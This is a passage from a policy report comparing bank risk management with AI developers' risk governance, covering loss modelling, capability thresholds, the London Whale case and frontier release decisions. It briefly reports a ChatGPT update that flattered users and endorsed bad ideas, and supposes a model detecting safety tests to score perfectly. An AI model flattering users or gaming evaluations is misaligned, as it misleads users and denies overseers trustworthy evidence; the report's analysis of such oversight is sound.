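The focus on the bank's own losses also affects how closely the bank checks a model. SR 26-2 tells banks to judge a model's materiality by its purpose and exposure, and suggests portfolio size as a measure of exposure. Suppose a bank uses a model to score borrowers for an emergency loan programme that lends $2 million in total to 5,000 people. A bad score could ruin some of them, but $2 million is trivial for a large bank, so the model would probably get a light review. An AI developer that copied this definition of materiality could fail to count most of the harm its systems did to other people.

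### Impact times likelihood

NIST counts more kinds of loss. Its Playbook's advice on risk tolerance covers human and environmental losses as well as financial and reputational ones, and gives a formula:

risk ≈ impact × likelihood

A company can multiply numerical estimates of the two or combine them qualitatively, then place the result on a scale such as red, amber and green. NIST also mentions simulations and econometric methods for companies that want more precision. Three of the four references for this advice come from finance: SR 11-7, which is the Federal Reserve's 2011 letter, the OCC's statement of its risk appetite, and an article from GARP, the risk managers' association. The formula itself probably didn't come from banking, since SR 11-7 doesn't contain it and engineers and insurers use it too.

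Qualitative scales are easy to use, but people often misread them. Suppose a company scores likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two scores. A billing error that happens every day and costs $10 gets a 5 for likelihood and a 1 for impact. A data leak that happens once a century and costs $1 billion gets a 1 and a 5. Both score 5 overall, but the expected annual losses are $3,650 and $10 million. The scale is good enough for deciding which of fifty systems to review first, as long as nobody treats the scores as amounts of money.

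### How banks modelled operational losses

Banks have tried the more precise version for operational risk, which covers losses from fraud, computer failures, lawsuits and similar events and is the part of banking that most resembles AI risk. Ames, Schuermann and Scott (2014) point out in *Bank Capital for Operational Risk* that model risk is itself a type of operational risk. Basel II let banks use internal models to set their capital for these losses too, and US regulators required the largest banks to do so.

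A bank first sorted its past losses into seven types of event and eight lines of business. For each combination that had enough data, it estimated how often losses occurred and how large they were. It then simulated many possible years, added up the losses in each, and held enough capital to cover the 99.9th percentile of annual losses, meaning all but the worst year in a thousand.

Banks usually modelled the frequency of losses with the Poisson distribution, and few people disputed that choice. For a bank that suffers two large frauds a year on average, the distribution gives no large frauds in about 14% of years and five or more in about 5%.

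They argued about the size of the losses. One common choice was the lognormal distribution, in which most losses are modest and a few are enormous. Suppose the median fraud costs $1 million. A second number, sigma, sets how extreme the largest frauds are. In a thousand simulated years there are about 2,000 frauds, and the worst year is usually the one with the largest fraud, so

capital ≈ $1 million × e^(3.29 × sigma)

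The 3.29 comes from the normal distribution, in which about one draw in 2,000 is more than 3.29 standard deviations above the average. If sigma is 2, the bank needs about $720 million.

But the bank has to estimate sigma from its own records, and ten years of records would contain only about 20 frauds. An estimate based on so few would typically be off by about 0.3. A sigma of 1.7 gives capital of about $270 million, and a sigma of 2.3 gives about $1.9 billion. Two banks with identical risks could easily arrive at those two figures without either making a mistake.

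Ames and colleagues show the same thing with a real US bank, which they don't name. Several versions of the lognormal model fitted its data almost equally well but implied capital of $500 million, $1 billion or $5 billion. They call this all too common and say many banks had no more than 10 or 15 years of data from which to estimate a loss expected once in a thousand years.

### Why supervisors gave up on the models

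Banks tried to make up for the shortage by pooling records of their losses. The largest pool, ORX, had 65 member firms in 20 countries by 2014 and held records of about 350,000 losses of more than €20,000 each. To protect its members, ORX removed the description of each event and kept only the region, the line of business and the type of loss. A bank could see that another firm had suffered a huge loss but not whether the same thing could happen to it. Banks that had never helped to set LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, could see their required capital rise because other banks had paid fines for rigging it.

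The models also assumed that losses were independent of one another, but after 2008, banks faced repeated lawsuits over the same bad mortgages.

Better controls rarely reduced the capital figure, because a fraud stayed in the data even after the bank closed the gap that had allowed it. Banks could also ask experts to imagine losses that had not happened yet, but US supervisors worried that banks would understate these to hold less capital. The industry believed that supervisors would accept such scenarios only when they raised the capital figure. Ames and colleagues thought the exercise was still worth doing, because experts who discuss a possible disaster often see how to prevent it.

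Two of the three worked at the risk consultancy Oliver Wyman, and the third took part through a consulting arrangement with the bank State Street. Banks wanted lower capital requirements, so all three had an interest in complaining that the models could only push capital up. But other researchers were at least as harsh about the statistics. Cope, Mignola and colleagues examined whether banks had enough data to meet the 99.9% standard in *Challenges and pitfalls in measuring operational risk from loss data*, and called many of the problems "insurmountable".

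In March 2016 the Basel Committee, which writes international banking rules, proposed replacing the internal models with a single formula based on a bank's financial statements and past losses. The committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) cited the models' complexity and the wide range of modelling practices, which made banks' capital ratios hard to compare and eroded confidence in them. The committee published the final standard in December 2017 and let countries decide whether to use the loss data, according to ORX's *Basel III SMA implementation tracker*.

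In *Comments on the BCBS proposal for a New Standardized Approach*, Mignola, Ugoccioni and Cope (2016) found that the formula did not respond properly when a bank's risks changed. All three had worked on the earlier paper that strongly criticized the models. Migueis (2018), a Federal Reserve economist, argues in *Forward-looking and Incentive-compatible Operational Risk Capital Framework* that banks could game the models and that the formula is insensitive to risk.

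The United States is only now making the change. The largest US banks still calculate operational risk under the old rules, according to the law firm Moore & Van Allen's *Capital Recalibration*. In March 2026 the agencies proposed replacing those rules with a charge based on a bank's volume of business (OCC, *Regulatory Capital*, 2026). Travis Hill, who chairs the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, doubted at the time that a complex formula could measure operational risk accurately, according to American Banker's *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*. On 1 December the Federal Reserve's Michelle Bowman said she expected to finalise the rules shortly (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*).

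The banks' models failed even though frauds have a dollar value and thousands of people had spent more than a decade recording them. They failed because capital depended on the rarest losses, and the records contained hardly any of those. AI harms don't come in dollars, but the banks' experience suggests that putting a dollar value on them would not be enough to estimate them reliably.

### From two frauds a year to a $10 trillion catastrophe

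Multiplying frequency by severity works well for ordinary losses. If a bank expects two frauds a year at $5 million each, its expected annual loss is $10 million. After a few years of checking this estimate against its accounts, the bank will know whether the estimate is badly wrong.

Now suppose an AI system could cause a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion. If the annual probability is one in a thousand, the expected loss is $10 billion a year. If it is one in a million, the expected loss is $10 million a year, the same as for the two frauds. Careful people could arrive at either estimate, because the two differ only in the probability, which is the number people know least about.

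Waiting for evidence hardly helps. A century without a catastrophe would have a probability of about 90% in the first case and 99.99% in the second, so it would barely favour one estimate over the other. The technology would also change so much in that time that the early years would provide little evidence about the later ones.

The banks' capital rule leads to an even stranger result, because a company that followed it would hold no capital against a catastrophe with an annual probability of one in a million. Such a catastrophe is absent from more than 999 of every 1,000 simulated years, so the loss at the 99.9th percentile, which sets the capital requirement, is zero. The rule is reasonable for a bank, which wants to survive almost every year. It was never meant for a catastrophe whose losses no company could pay and whose victims would not all be alive to receive compensation.

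Expected loss can still help a developer compare safeguards. A filter that stops half of all attempts to misuse a model halves the expected loss, whether that loss is $10 billion or $10 million a year, so the developer can rank its safeguards without knowing the probability of harm. It can't decide as easily whether a filter that costs $100 million a year is worth having, because the filter would save $5 billion a year in the first case and $5 million in the second.

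### Why developers use capability thresholds

Developers of frontier systems have mostly avoided stating harm as a loss. They use capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards. For example, a company might commit that if a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the company will protect the model against theft and block such requests before release. A risk threshold, by contrast, limits the chance of harm, for example to 1% a year.

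*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommended that companies decide how much risk was acceptable and use that to help set their capability thresholds. It recommended relying mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions, arguing that estimates of AI risk were not yet reliable enough.

The practical case for capability thresholds is strong. A developer can test a model's abilities in-house before release. To estimate the risk, it would also need to know how many people want to make a weapon, how many of them would use the model, how often they would succeed, and how many people they would kill.

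But a capability threshold doesn't remove the need to estimate probability. Deciding that a model just below the threshold is safe enough to release with weaker protection implies a view of the risk. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) complain that developers set their risk tolerance implicitly, through the safeguards they choose, and that most outsiders can't tell what it is. They also found that developers' safety policies generally did not build on or cite the risk management literature. If that is right, bank methods had little influence on the documents that matter most at frontier companies, at least up to early 2025.

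Campos and colleagues would start by setting an explicit limit on risk, preferably expressed as probability multiplied by severity over a period of time. Where severity is hard to measure, a developer could describe a harmful scenario and limit its probability, for example to a 10% chance a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They would prefer regulators to set the limit, as the US aviation regulator does. Its standard allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single plane.

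The developer then turns the limit into things it can measure. A key risk indicator might be the model's score on a set of hacking tasks, and a key control indicator might be how well the developer protects the model against theft. The developer's risk tolerance and the model's level of capability together determine how strong the safeguards must be. Campos and colleagues give a fictional example in which a model that solves 60% of the tasks in Cybench, a hacking test, requires a particular level of security to keep the yearly risk of $500 million in damage below 1%.

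To connect the test score to the damage, they propose asking experts, in several rounds, which tasks a model would have to complete before it made a given attack more likely. One of their examples is an increase of 10 percentage points in a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large US company. They concede in a footnote that such links are still hard to establish. The example limit would also allow a system with a 0.9% yearly chance of causing $50 billion in damage, even though its expected loss is $450 million a year. A developer could fix this by setting lower probability limits for larger losses.

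Banks' operational-risk departments also use key risk indicators, and the framework has a chief risk officer, a risk committee and an internal audit team. But Campos and colleagues name aviation and nuclear power as their models. Banking's influence on the organisation chart is plausible, but its influence on the method of estimating risk is weaker.

### Estimates for AI-enabled cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) covers nine scenarios in which attackers use AI. For each, it estimates how much AI increases the expected harm and which factors contribute most. It distinguishes between AI making attacks more successful, making them more numerous, and opening up new targets.

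A made-up example shows why the distinction matters. Suppose 100 criminal groups each attempt 20 attacks a year, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected loss is

100 × 20 × 0.05 × $1 million = $100 million

With AI, each group attempts 30 attacks, 6% succeed, and the average loss rises to $1.5 million because the groups can now take on larger companies:

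100 × 30 × 0.06 × $1.5 million = $270 million

AI has added $170 million a year to losses from cyberattacks. The success rate rose by a fifth, while the number of attacks and the average loss per successful attack each rose by half. A developer that tested only whether its model made attacks more successful would miss most of the increase. Blocking accounts that run attacks in bulk might reduce losses more than making the model worse at hacking.

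The method's weakness is that errors in the inputs multiply too. If each of the four inputs is typically wrong by a factor of two, the product will typically be wrong by a factor of about four, so the $270 million could easily be $70 million or $1.1 billion. That assumes the errors are independent, so that they partly cancel out. If the same experts supplied all four numbers and were too pessimistic about all of them, the true figure could be sixteen times lower.

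Murray and colleagues set out the general method in a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). Its sources again suggest that the method draws more on safety engineering than on banking. They include a textbook on probabilistic risk analysis, a technique nuclear engineers use to calculate how a chain of failures could lead to an accident, and a study of how to elicit expert judgement about critical infrastructure.

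Cybercrime is about the easiest AI harm to estimate as a loss. Attacks happen every day, victims can often put a dollar figure on the damage, and investigators sometimes find out whether the attackers used AI. If a risk model predicts $270 million in losses and companies report $2 billion, its builders can look for the mistake. Bank validators call this comparison outcomes analysis. Nobody can make it for an engineered pandemic, and success with cybercrime would not show that the method works for pandemics.

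*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* presents its estimates as a first attempt, partly so that others can criticise them. That seems the right use for them for now. A critic can dispute a success rate of 6% and suggest 12%, but can't do the same with a developer's statement that a risk is "moderate". The danger is that a company's managers will look only at the total. At the more enthusiastic banks Mikes studied, a risk figure went straight into decisions about pay and capital, and AI estimates are not ready to be used that way.

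### What insurers can price

Insurers have to estimate the probability of a loss to set a premium. If a well-informed insurer offered to cover a developer's worst risks, its premium would reflect an estimate that the insurer would lose money by getting wrong. This makes premiums an attractive alternative to estimates from developers or their critics.

In late 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that the insurers AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to sell business policies that excluded liabilities from AI. The industry fears many simultaneous claims more than one large claim. If thousands of companies rent the same model and it develops a fault, they may all claim at once, and an insurer can't rely on premiums from customers without losses to pay the rest.

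A premium is also a poor measure of catastrophic risk, even when an insurer is willing to sell, because policies limit what the insurer pays. If the limit is $500 million, the insurer's expected annual cost for a $10 trillion catastrophe with an annual probability of one in a thousand is $500,000. The other $9.9995 trillion of the loss falls on everyone else and does not affect the price. Insurance can therefore give a developer a reason to prevent chatbot errors and data leaks, but much less reason to prevent the disasters that capability thresholds address.

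Banks' experience with operational risk suggests that insuring even ordinary AI harms will take time to get right. Basel II allowed insurance to reduce a bank's operational-risk capital by up to 20%. By 2014 no US bank had claimed the reduction, as far as Ames and colleagues knew, and the European banks that did had received far less than the maximum. The insurers' categories didn't match the regulators', so it was hard to tell which losses a policy covered. Supervisors also worried that insurers would dispute large claims and pay too late to help. An AI developer that counts insurance among its safeguards should first check what the policy excludes.

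### Buffers for the whole sector

Every approach so far sets limits for one developer at a time. Suppose ten developers each accept a 1% yearly chance of causing a disaster. If the risks are independent and each developer stays within its limit, society still faces about a 9.6% yearly chance that at least one of them does, nearly ten times the risk each developer accepted.

Bank regulators dealt with a similar problem after 2008. Basel III added requirements that depend on the state of the whole financial system, including an extra capital buffer that supervisors can raise when lending grows unusually fast. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes an equivalent for the systems that frontier developers use internally. Safeguards would tighten for all developers when capabilities grow quickly across the sector, and the most important developers would face the strictest rules.

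The buffers would be testing, audits, isolation from networks and limits on the speed of deployment. Bank capital absorbs a loss after it has happened, while these measures can only make the loss less likely. Mehta also points out that a central bank can lend to banks in a crisis, but no equivalent rescue exists if a misaligned system spreads.

Three measurements would determine the size of a developer's buffer. The first, effective compute-at-risk, is meant to show how much of the world a model could affect:

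compute-at-risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1. A model with 100 units of training compute, an autonomy of 0.8 and a reach of 0.5 would score 40. If another assessor put its autonomy at 0.4, the score would fall to 20. The formula does not include the chance that the model will misbehave.

Autonomy is also scored relative to the most autonomous system seen so far, and reach relative to the most widely deployed one. If every developer's systems became twice as autonomous in a year, the leading system would still score 1. Mehta regards this as an advantage because the scale keeps up with the technology, but it looks like a flaw in a monitoring system meant to detect a dangerous build-up across the sector. The proposal partly compensates by also tracking benchmark results and dangerous-capability tests.

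The next measurement adds up the hours that experts have spent attacking the model, and gives more weight to independent testers and to those with greater access. Hours with full access to the model's internals count fully, while hours with ordinary outside access count for a fifth. If a company's own staff get an independence weight of 0.3, a thousand hours of their work with full access would count as 300, while a thousand hours by fully independent outsiders with ordinary access would count as 200. The developer controls the access, so it could favour its own testers while appearing to follow the formula. Mehta describes the access weights as placeholders that a pilot would have to calibrate.

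The last measurement is how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure, for example by refusing dangerous requests however the user phrases them. It comes closest to measuring risk directly, but a model that detected the tests could get a perfect score.

The paper contains no experiments, so it doesn't show that its measurements track risk. All three scores could improve while the chance of a catastrophe rose. Mehta anticipates the objection that the scores are "estimates layered on estimates" and could give false assurance, and replies that they should be tested in pilot exercises before anyone relies on them. Banks gamed their own capital calculations by choosing convenient assumptions, so Basel set a floor. If a bank's model puts its risk-weighted assets at $50 billion and the standard method gives $100 billion, the bank has to use at least $72.5 billion. Mehta suggests standard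 scoring tables to play a similar role for AI. A floor limits how far a company can manipulate a score, but it doesn't make the score a better measure of risk.

The more promising part of the proposal, which doesn't depend on the scores, is that developers would report serious findings to a central coordinator. The coordinator could notice, for example, that the same jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) worked at two companies in the same month. Nobody would need to estimate the loss from it to see that other companies should check for it. Mehta admits that bank supervisors needed decades of reporting before they could measure the connections between banks, and that nothing similar exists for AI. The coordinator should also learn from ORX and keep a description of what went wrong, because other developers couldn't tell what to fix from the category and cost alone.

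## Does independent challenge stop bad decisions? Cases from banks and AI developers

A good risk estimate helps only if somebody acts on it. Banks give that job to a risk function that is separate from the business and is supposed to be able to overrule it. AI developers could copy this arrangement even if banks' loss models don't suit them, so its record matters to them. The best-documented test came at JPMorgan Chase in early 2012, less than a year after SR 11-7 was issued. The bank had model validators, risk limits, internal auditors and on-site government examiners, but still lost about $6.2 billion on one portfolio.

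### The London Whale

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. Its London traders also ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. One trader's positions were so large that rivals called him the London Whale.

A task force of JPMorgan Chase managers published its findings in January 2013, and the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* in March. According to JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), a committee of the bank's directors agreed with the substance of the managers' report, though a footnote says regulators might see the facts differently. The subcommittee saw them differently and accused the bank of hiding losses and misleading the OCC. But the two reports largely agree about the risk model.

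In late 2011 the bank told the office to reduce the capital its positions tied up. Selling the derivatives would have been expensive, so the traders bought new ones meant to offset the old. The portfolio's net face value grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in three months.

By mid-January the new trades had pushed the whole bank over its $125 million limit on value-at-risk (VaR), JPMorgan's estimate of the daily loss it would exceed on about one trading day in twenty. The bank breached the limit four days in a row. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, approved a temporary rise to $140 million. The office expected a new VaR model to end the breach.

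The man who built that model had never built a VaR model before, and he reported to the trader who had asked for it. The bank's validators, the Model Review Group, warned that the model ran on a series of spreadsheets that staff filled in by copying and pasting, a process prone to error. They settled for limited back-testing. The trader told the model's builder to keep up the pressure on the validators. The validators approved the model at the end of January, with a plan that required the office to automate the calculation. The task force found some evidence that they had hurried because of the pressure, and thought they might have been more willing to overlook the flaws.

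The office's VaR fell overnight from $132 million to $66 million, and the breach was over.

Part of the fall probably came from a mistake in a formula. The spreadsheet was supposed to measure each change in a rate by dividing it by the average of the old and new values, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the correct answer is 10 ÷ 105, or 9.5%, but the spreadsheet would give 10 ÷ 210, or 4.8%. The error made markets look about half as volatile as they were. Validators who recalculated a few rows by hand would have had a good chance of finding it.

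The office never finished automating the model. In May the bank found the problems, went back to the old model and corrected the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

VaR was only one of the office's risk limits, and the Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of its limits and warning levels between January and April. By April, a measure of the portfolio's sensitivity to small changes in credit spreads was more than 1,000% over its limit. In late February, another model estimated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a very bad year, and a senior risk manager in the office dismissed the figure as "garbage". The actual loss was almost exactly that amount. The match was partly luck, because the model estimated an extreme loss, not the likely one, but an estimate that large called for an investigation.

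The portfolio lost $100 million in January, $69 million in February and $550 million in March. The head of the office ordered the traders to stop trading on 23 March. Most of the $6.2 billion in losses came after that, as the bank tried to get out of positions that other traders now knew about. Stopping in January would have cost much less, though unwinding the smaller portfolio would also have cost money.

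### Which part of effective challenge was missing

The validators were separate from the traders and competent enough to see that the spreadsheets were dangerous, though they missed the formula error and asked for too little testing. They mainly lacked influence. They could attach a condition to their approval, but nobody made the office meet it, and the model stayed in use when the office didn't. Such a condition needs a deadline after which the model switches off automatically, so that the business has to ask for an extension and the validators don't have to start a dispute.

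Risk managers inside the office were in an even weaker position. The task force found that they had too little standing to challenge the traders. When a limit constrained trading, the usual response was to question the limit. The office's risk committee met infrequently, and all its regular members came from the office.

A correct VaR model might not have prevented the loss, because staff ignored several other measures that were working. But VaR was the measure that had reached the chief executive in January, and the bank published it every quarter. A figure of $129 million, well above the office's limit of $95 million, would have been harder to dismiss than a technical measure that few people outside the office followed.

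In its interim *CIO Task Force Update* (July 2012), JPMorgan Chase called the office's judgement, execution and escalation "poor" and admitted that scrutiny had not kept pace with the portfolio. The directors' later remedies mostly concerned the standing of the risk function. JPMorgan Chase said that a board committee would have to approve the hiring or firing of the chief risk officer, and that managers should consult the committee on the officer's pay. The committee would also get more systematic reports on model approvals and responses to breached limits. Internal audit was to recruit people with risk expertise and examine the risk function more regularly.

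The board also halved Dimon's pay for 2012, from $23 million to $11.5 million, taking the whole cut from his bonus. JPMorgan still made a record profit of $21.3 billion that year. It could absorb a failure of this size and learn from it, but frontier developers may not be able to do the same with the failures they worry about most.

### Do stronger risk officers make banks safer?

The London Whale became famous, and led to a Senate hearing, because the controls failed. When a validator stops a bad model, it draws no such attention, so cases like this one make independent challenge look less effective than it is. Statistical studies avoid that problem by comparing many banks, including those with no major incident.

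Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, which the *Journal of Finance* published the following year, studied 72 US bank holding companies that owned 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. They read the banks' filings from 1994 to 2009 and built an index of the strength of each risk function from six facts:

- whether the bank had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
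- whether the officer was among the five best-paid executives
- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether the board's risk committee had an independent director with experience in finance
- whether that committee met more often than average

They weighted the six measures using a statistical method that identifies what the measures have in common, so they didn't have to decide which mattered most. They then calculated each bank's tail risk, the average fall in its share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Tail risk averaged 4.7%.

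Banks with stronger risk functions had lower tail risk the following year. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher on an index of risk-function strength had 5.4% to 13.2% less tail risk, depending on the method. Their average loss on a bad day was between 4.1% and 4.4%, compared with 4.7%. This is a useful reduction, but it would not keep a bank with disastrous assets out of trouble.

The index also predicted how banks did in the financial crisis. Banks with stronger risk functions in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans and higher profits in 2007 and 2008, and their tail risk was about 11% lower for each standard deviation increase in the index. The study doesn't establish that they did better by holding fewer risky mortgage securities, because that difference lost its statistical significance when Ellul and Yerramilli accounted for how such holdings rise with a bank's size. It is therefore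 better evidence that these banks did well than of which decisions their risk officers changed.

Cause is hard to establish. A cautious bank might take fewer risks and also pay its risk officer well, in which case the officer deserves little of the credit. Ellul and Yerramilli tested this using the Russian financial crisis of 1998. If banks adjusted their controls to their risks, those that suffered most in 1998 should have strengthened their risk functions most afterwards. They didn't, and their risk functions remained weaker than other banks' in later years. This suggests that some banks have a lasting preference for risk, which affects both their trading and their attitude to people who object to it.

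The 13.2% estimate comes from comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of any culture that never changes. But this comparison can't rule out that a bank became more cautious after a bad year, and so sold its riskiest assets and promoted its risk officer at the same time. Further tests suggested that such caution couldn't explain the whole result, but Ellul and Yerramilli acknowledge that its effect is very hard to separate from that of a stronger risk officer.

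Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, examined whom the chief risk officer reported to at 372 US banks. Where the officer reported directly to the board instead of the chief executive, the bank's share returns and return on equity were significantly less bad in 2007 and 2008. More familiar signs of good governance, such as an independent board, were mostly unrelated or negatively related to performance. The finding fits the JPMorgan directors' remedies well. However, it comes from a single crisis, and a board that insists on hearing from the risk officer directly may be unusually careful in other ways.

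Neither study counted how often risk officers said no or tracked what happened next. Titles and pay are only proxies for influence, and they can mislead. Only 40% of the banks in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample had a chief risk officer in 1994, but all had one by 2008, in the middle of the financial crisis. JPMorgan also had one in 2012, when it suffered the London Whale trading losses.

US supervisors now put less weight on structure. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies write that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure". They still expect challengers to be independent enough to be objective and to have enough standing to get changes made, and they warn about conflicting incentives between model developers and validators. But they discuss internal audit only for cases where it is part of a bank's model risk management,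 whereas the 2011 guidance treated it as a standard part.

JPMorgan's case partly supports the new wording, since the Model Review Group's place on the organisation chart did not make its review rigorous. But the case also shows the wording's risk, because the person who built JPMorgan's model sincerely believed it was more accurate than the old one. Under the new wording, a bank under pressure to launch could decide that a thorough review by the developer's colleagues is good enough.

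### Three lines of defence for AI developers

Jonas Schuett's *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023) is the most detailed proposal for bringing this structure into AI companies. Research and product teams would be responsible for the risks of what they build. A second group, which might include risk, legal, compliance and safety specialists, would advise and challenge them. Internal auditors would check both and report to the board. Schuett expects the main benefits to be fewer gaps between teams and a board that relies less on what senior managers choose to tell it. He acknowledges that there is little evidence on how well the model works.

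The division between doing the work and checking it is harder to draw at a frontier developer than at a bank. The safety researchers who designed a model's safeguards are often the people who understand its dangers best. If they also judge whether the safeguards are good enough for release, they are checking their own work. Moving them to a separate department would make them independent, but they might then see the model too late to change it, as happened to many of the ethics staff in the field studies. A developer could instead let these researchers build the safeguards and have a smaller group, with full access to the model, try to break them.

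Schuett's *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024) covers internal audit, the last line of defence. Auditors could check whether the company ran the dangerous-capability tests it had promised, whether the testers had enough time, and whether anyone followed up the problems they found. Employees could also bring them concerns that managers had dismissed. Schuett cautions that senior managers might capture the auditors and that few auditors know enough about frontier systems to recognise a weak test.

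Audit is also slow. JPMorgan's auditors found weaknesses in how the London office measured risk and valued its positions, but they issued their report on 30 March 2012, a week after the head of the office had stopped the trading. An AI developer that releases a new model every few weeks would need its auditors to check the open conditions on each approval before launch, because an annual report would come too late.

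The structure has since entered European rules. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, asks developers to divide responsibility for the most serious risks into four parts:

| Responsibility | Who might hold it | Closest equivalent in a bank |
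|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the board | The board's risk committee |
| Ownership | Managers of research and products | The business |
| Support and monitoring | A chief risk officer or similar executive | The risk function |
| Assurance | A chief audit executive, with internal or external auditors | Internal audit |

Under the chapter, developers should also let staff challenge decisions about risk, protect them from retaliation, and give the people who assess risk enough independence and the right incentives to do so without bias. The chapter is closer to SR 11-7 on incentives than NIST's definition of effective challenge is.

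This structure resembles a bank's, but it needn't have come from banks. The Institute of Internal Auditors, whose members work in every industry, publishes the best-known version of the three lines model, so a developer could easily have learned it from its accountants.

### Who can stop a release

AI developers' frameworks set the capability thresholds for stronger safeguards and specify who decides whether a model is safe enough. The arrangements below come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of February 2026, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 and the two 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

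| Developer | Who assesses the risk | Who decides | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Internal teams, which prepare regular risk reports | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Independent experts review the risk reports in some circumstances |
| OpenAI | A Safety Advisory Group, using results from internal testers | The chief executive or a delegate; the board's safety committee can intervene | Outside testers and experts, where OpenAI thinks them worthwhile |
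| Google DeepMind | Internal teams, which prepare a case that the model is safe | Internal governance councils | Some outside testing, but no regular audit |

OpenAI's advisory group most closely resembles a bank's model validators. It reviews the evidence and recommends a decision, which the company's leaders can reject. It is weaker than the validators in one respect, because a bank's leaders know that an examiner may later ask why they overruled the validators. The board's Safety and Security Committee could ask OpenAI's leaders the same question. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee had the authority to delay a release until the company addressed safety concerns.

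Anthropic gives much more power to its Responsible Scaling Officer, who shares the final decision with the chief executive. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took the role in 2024. Unlike JPMorgan's validators, he was hard to ignore, but he also helped lead the research that produced the models. A bank would not let the head of its card division run model validation, however honest that person was. A deputy from outside the research team who could go directly to the board would add some independence without reducing the officer's influence.

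Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework named three councils that might review a response to a dangerous capability, two inside DeepMind and one in the wider company. Committees depend less on one person's courage, but they also make it harder for an outsider or a worried employee to tell who was responsible for a decision.

### What happened under pressure

OpenAI's board had clearer formal power to say no than any other body at a frontier developer, and in November 2023 it used that power to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive. The directors said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman was back within five days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. The dispute was not about a particular model, so it isn't good evidence of how the company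 checks releases, but it does show that a legal right to overrule someone has little effect when the staff and the main investor take the other side.

A smaller episode, closer to the validator's problem, came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT and the new version flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. The company wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that, before launch, some of its expert testers had thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off. But the model did well on standard tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Managers launched it, then began to withdraw it three days later.

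The testers were competent enough to notice the problem, but their evidence was an impression and the numbers were favourable. SR 11-7 had warned about this situation, in which people who benefit from a result are slow to question it. OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat such concerns about behaviour as a reason to block a launch even without a supporting measurement, which shifts the burden of proof towards those who want to launch. The company also deserves credit for publishing the testers' objection, which few banks would do voluntarily.

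Anthropic's record that spring was mixed. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached its threshold for help with chemical or biological weapons, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The threshold worked as intended, since an uncertain test result led to more protection. But eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covered theft by some sophisticated insiders. The company may well have had good technical reasons, but JPMorgan's managers also had reasons for raising the VaR limit in January 2012. When a company changes a limit just before it would bind, someone outside the team that needs the change should have to approve it and publish the reasons at once.

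Competition also gives developers a reason to loosen their limits. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic dropped its earlier promise to hold back unilaterally if its safeguards were not ready, arguing that a pause by one developer could leave the field to less careful ones. OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Both positions are reasonable for a single company, which is why banks have limits, such as minimum capital, that apply whatever their competitors do.

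The most recent dispute involves David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's public safety reports. He had resigned by early October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

Robinson was well placed to see the difference between what testers found and what the company published. But people satisfied with a company's culture don't usually resign in public, and a general complaint about culture can't be checked against a particular launch. A list of the releases that OpenAI delayed or changed because of its reviewers would be better evidence than either statement. Bank supervisors asked for that kind of record in 2011, and a developer could publish one with the confidential details removed.

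### Outside auditors and government evaluators

If a company can overrule its own reviewers without consequence, the obvious remedy is an outside reviewer. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 to require annual audits of frontier developers, but the governor vetoed it. Illinois enacted an audit requirement in July 2026. It is the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

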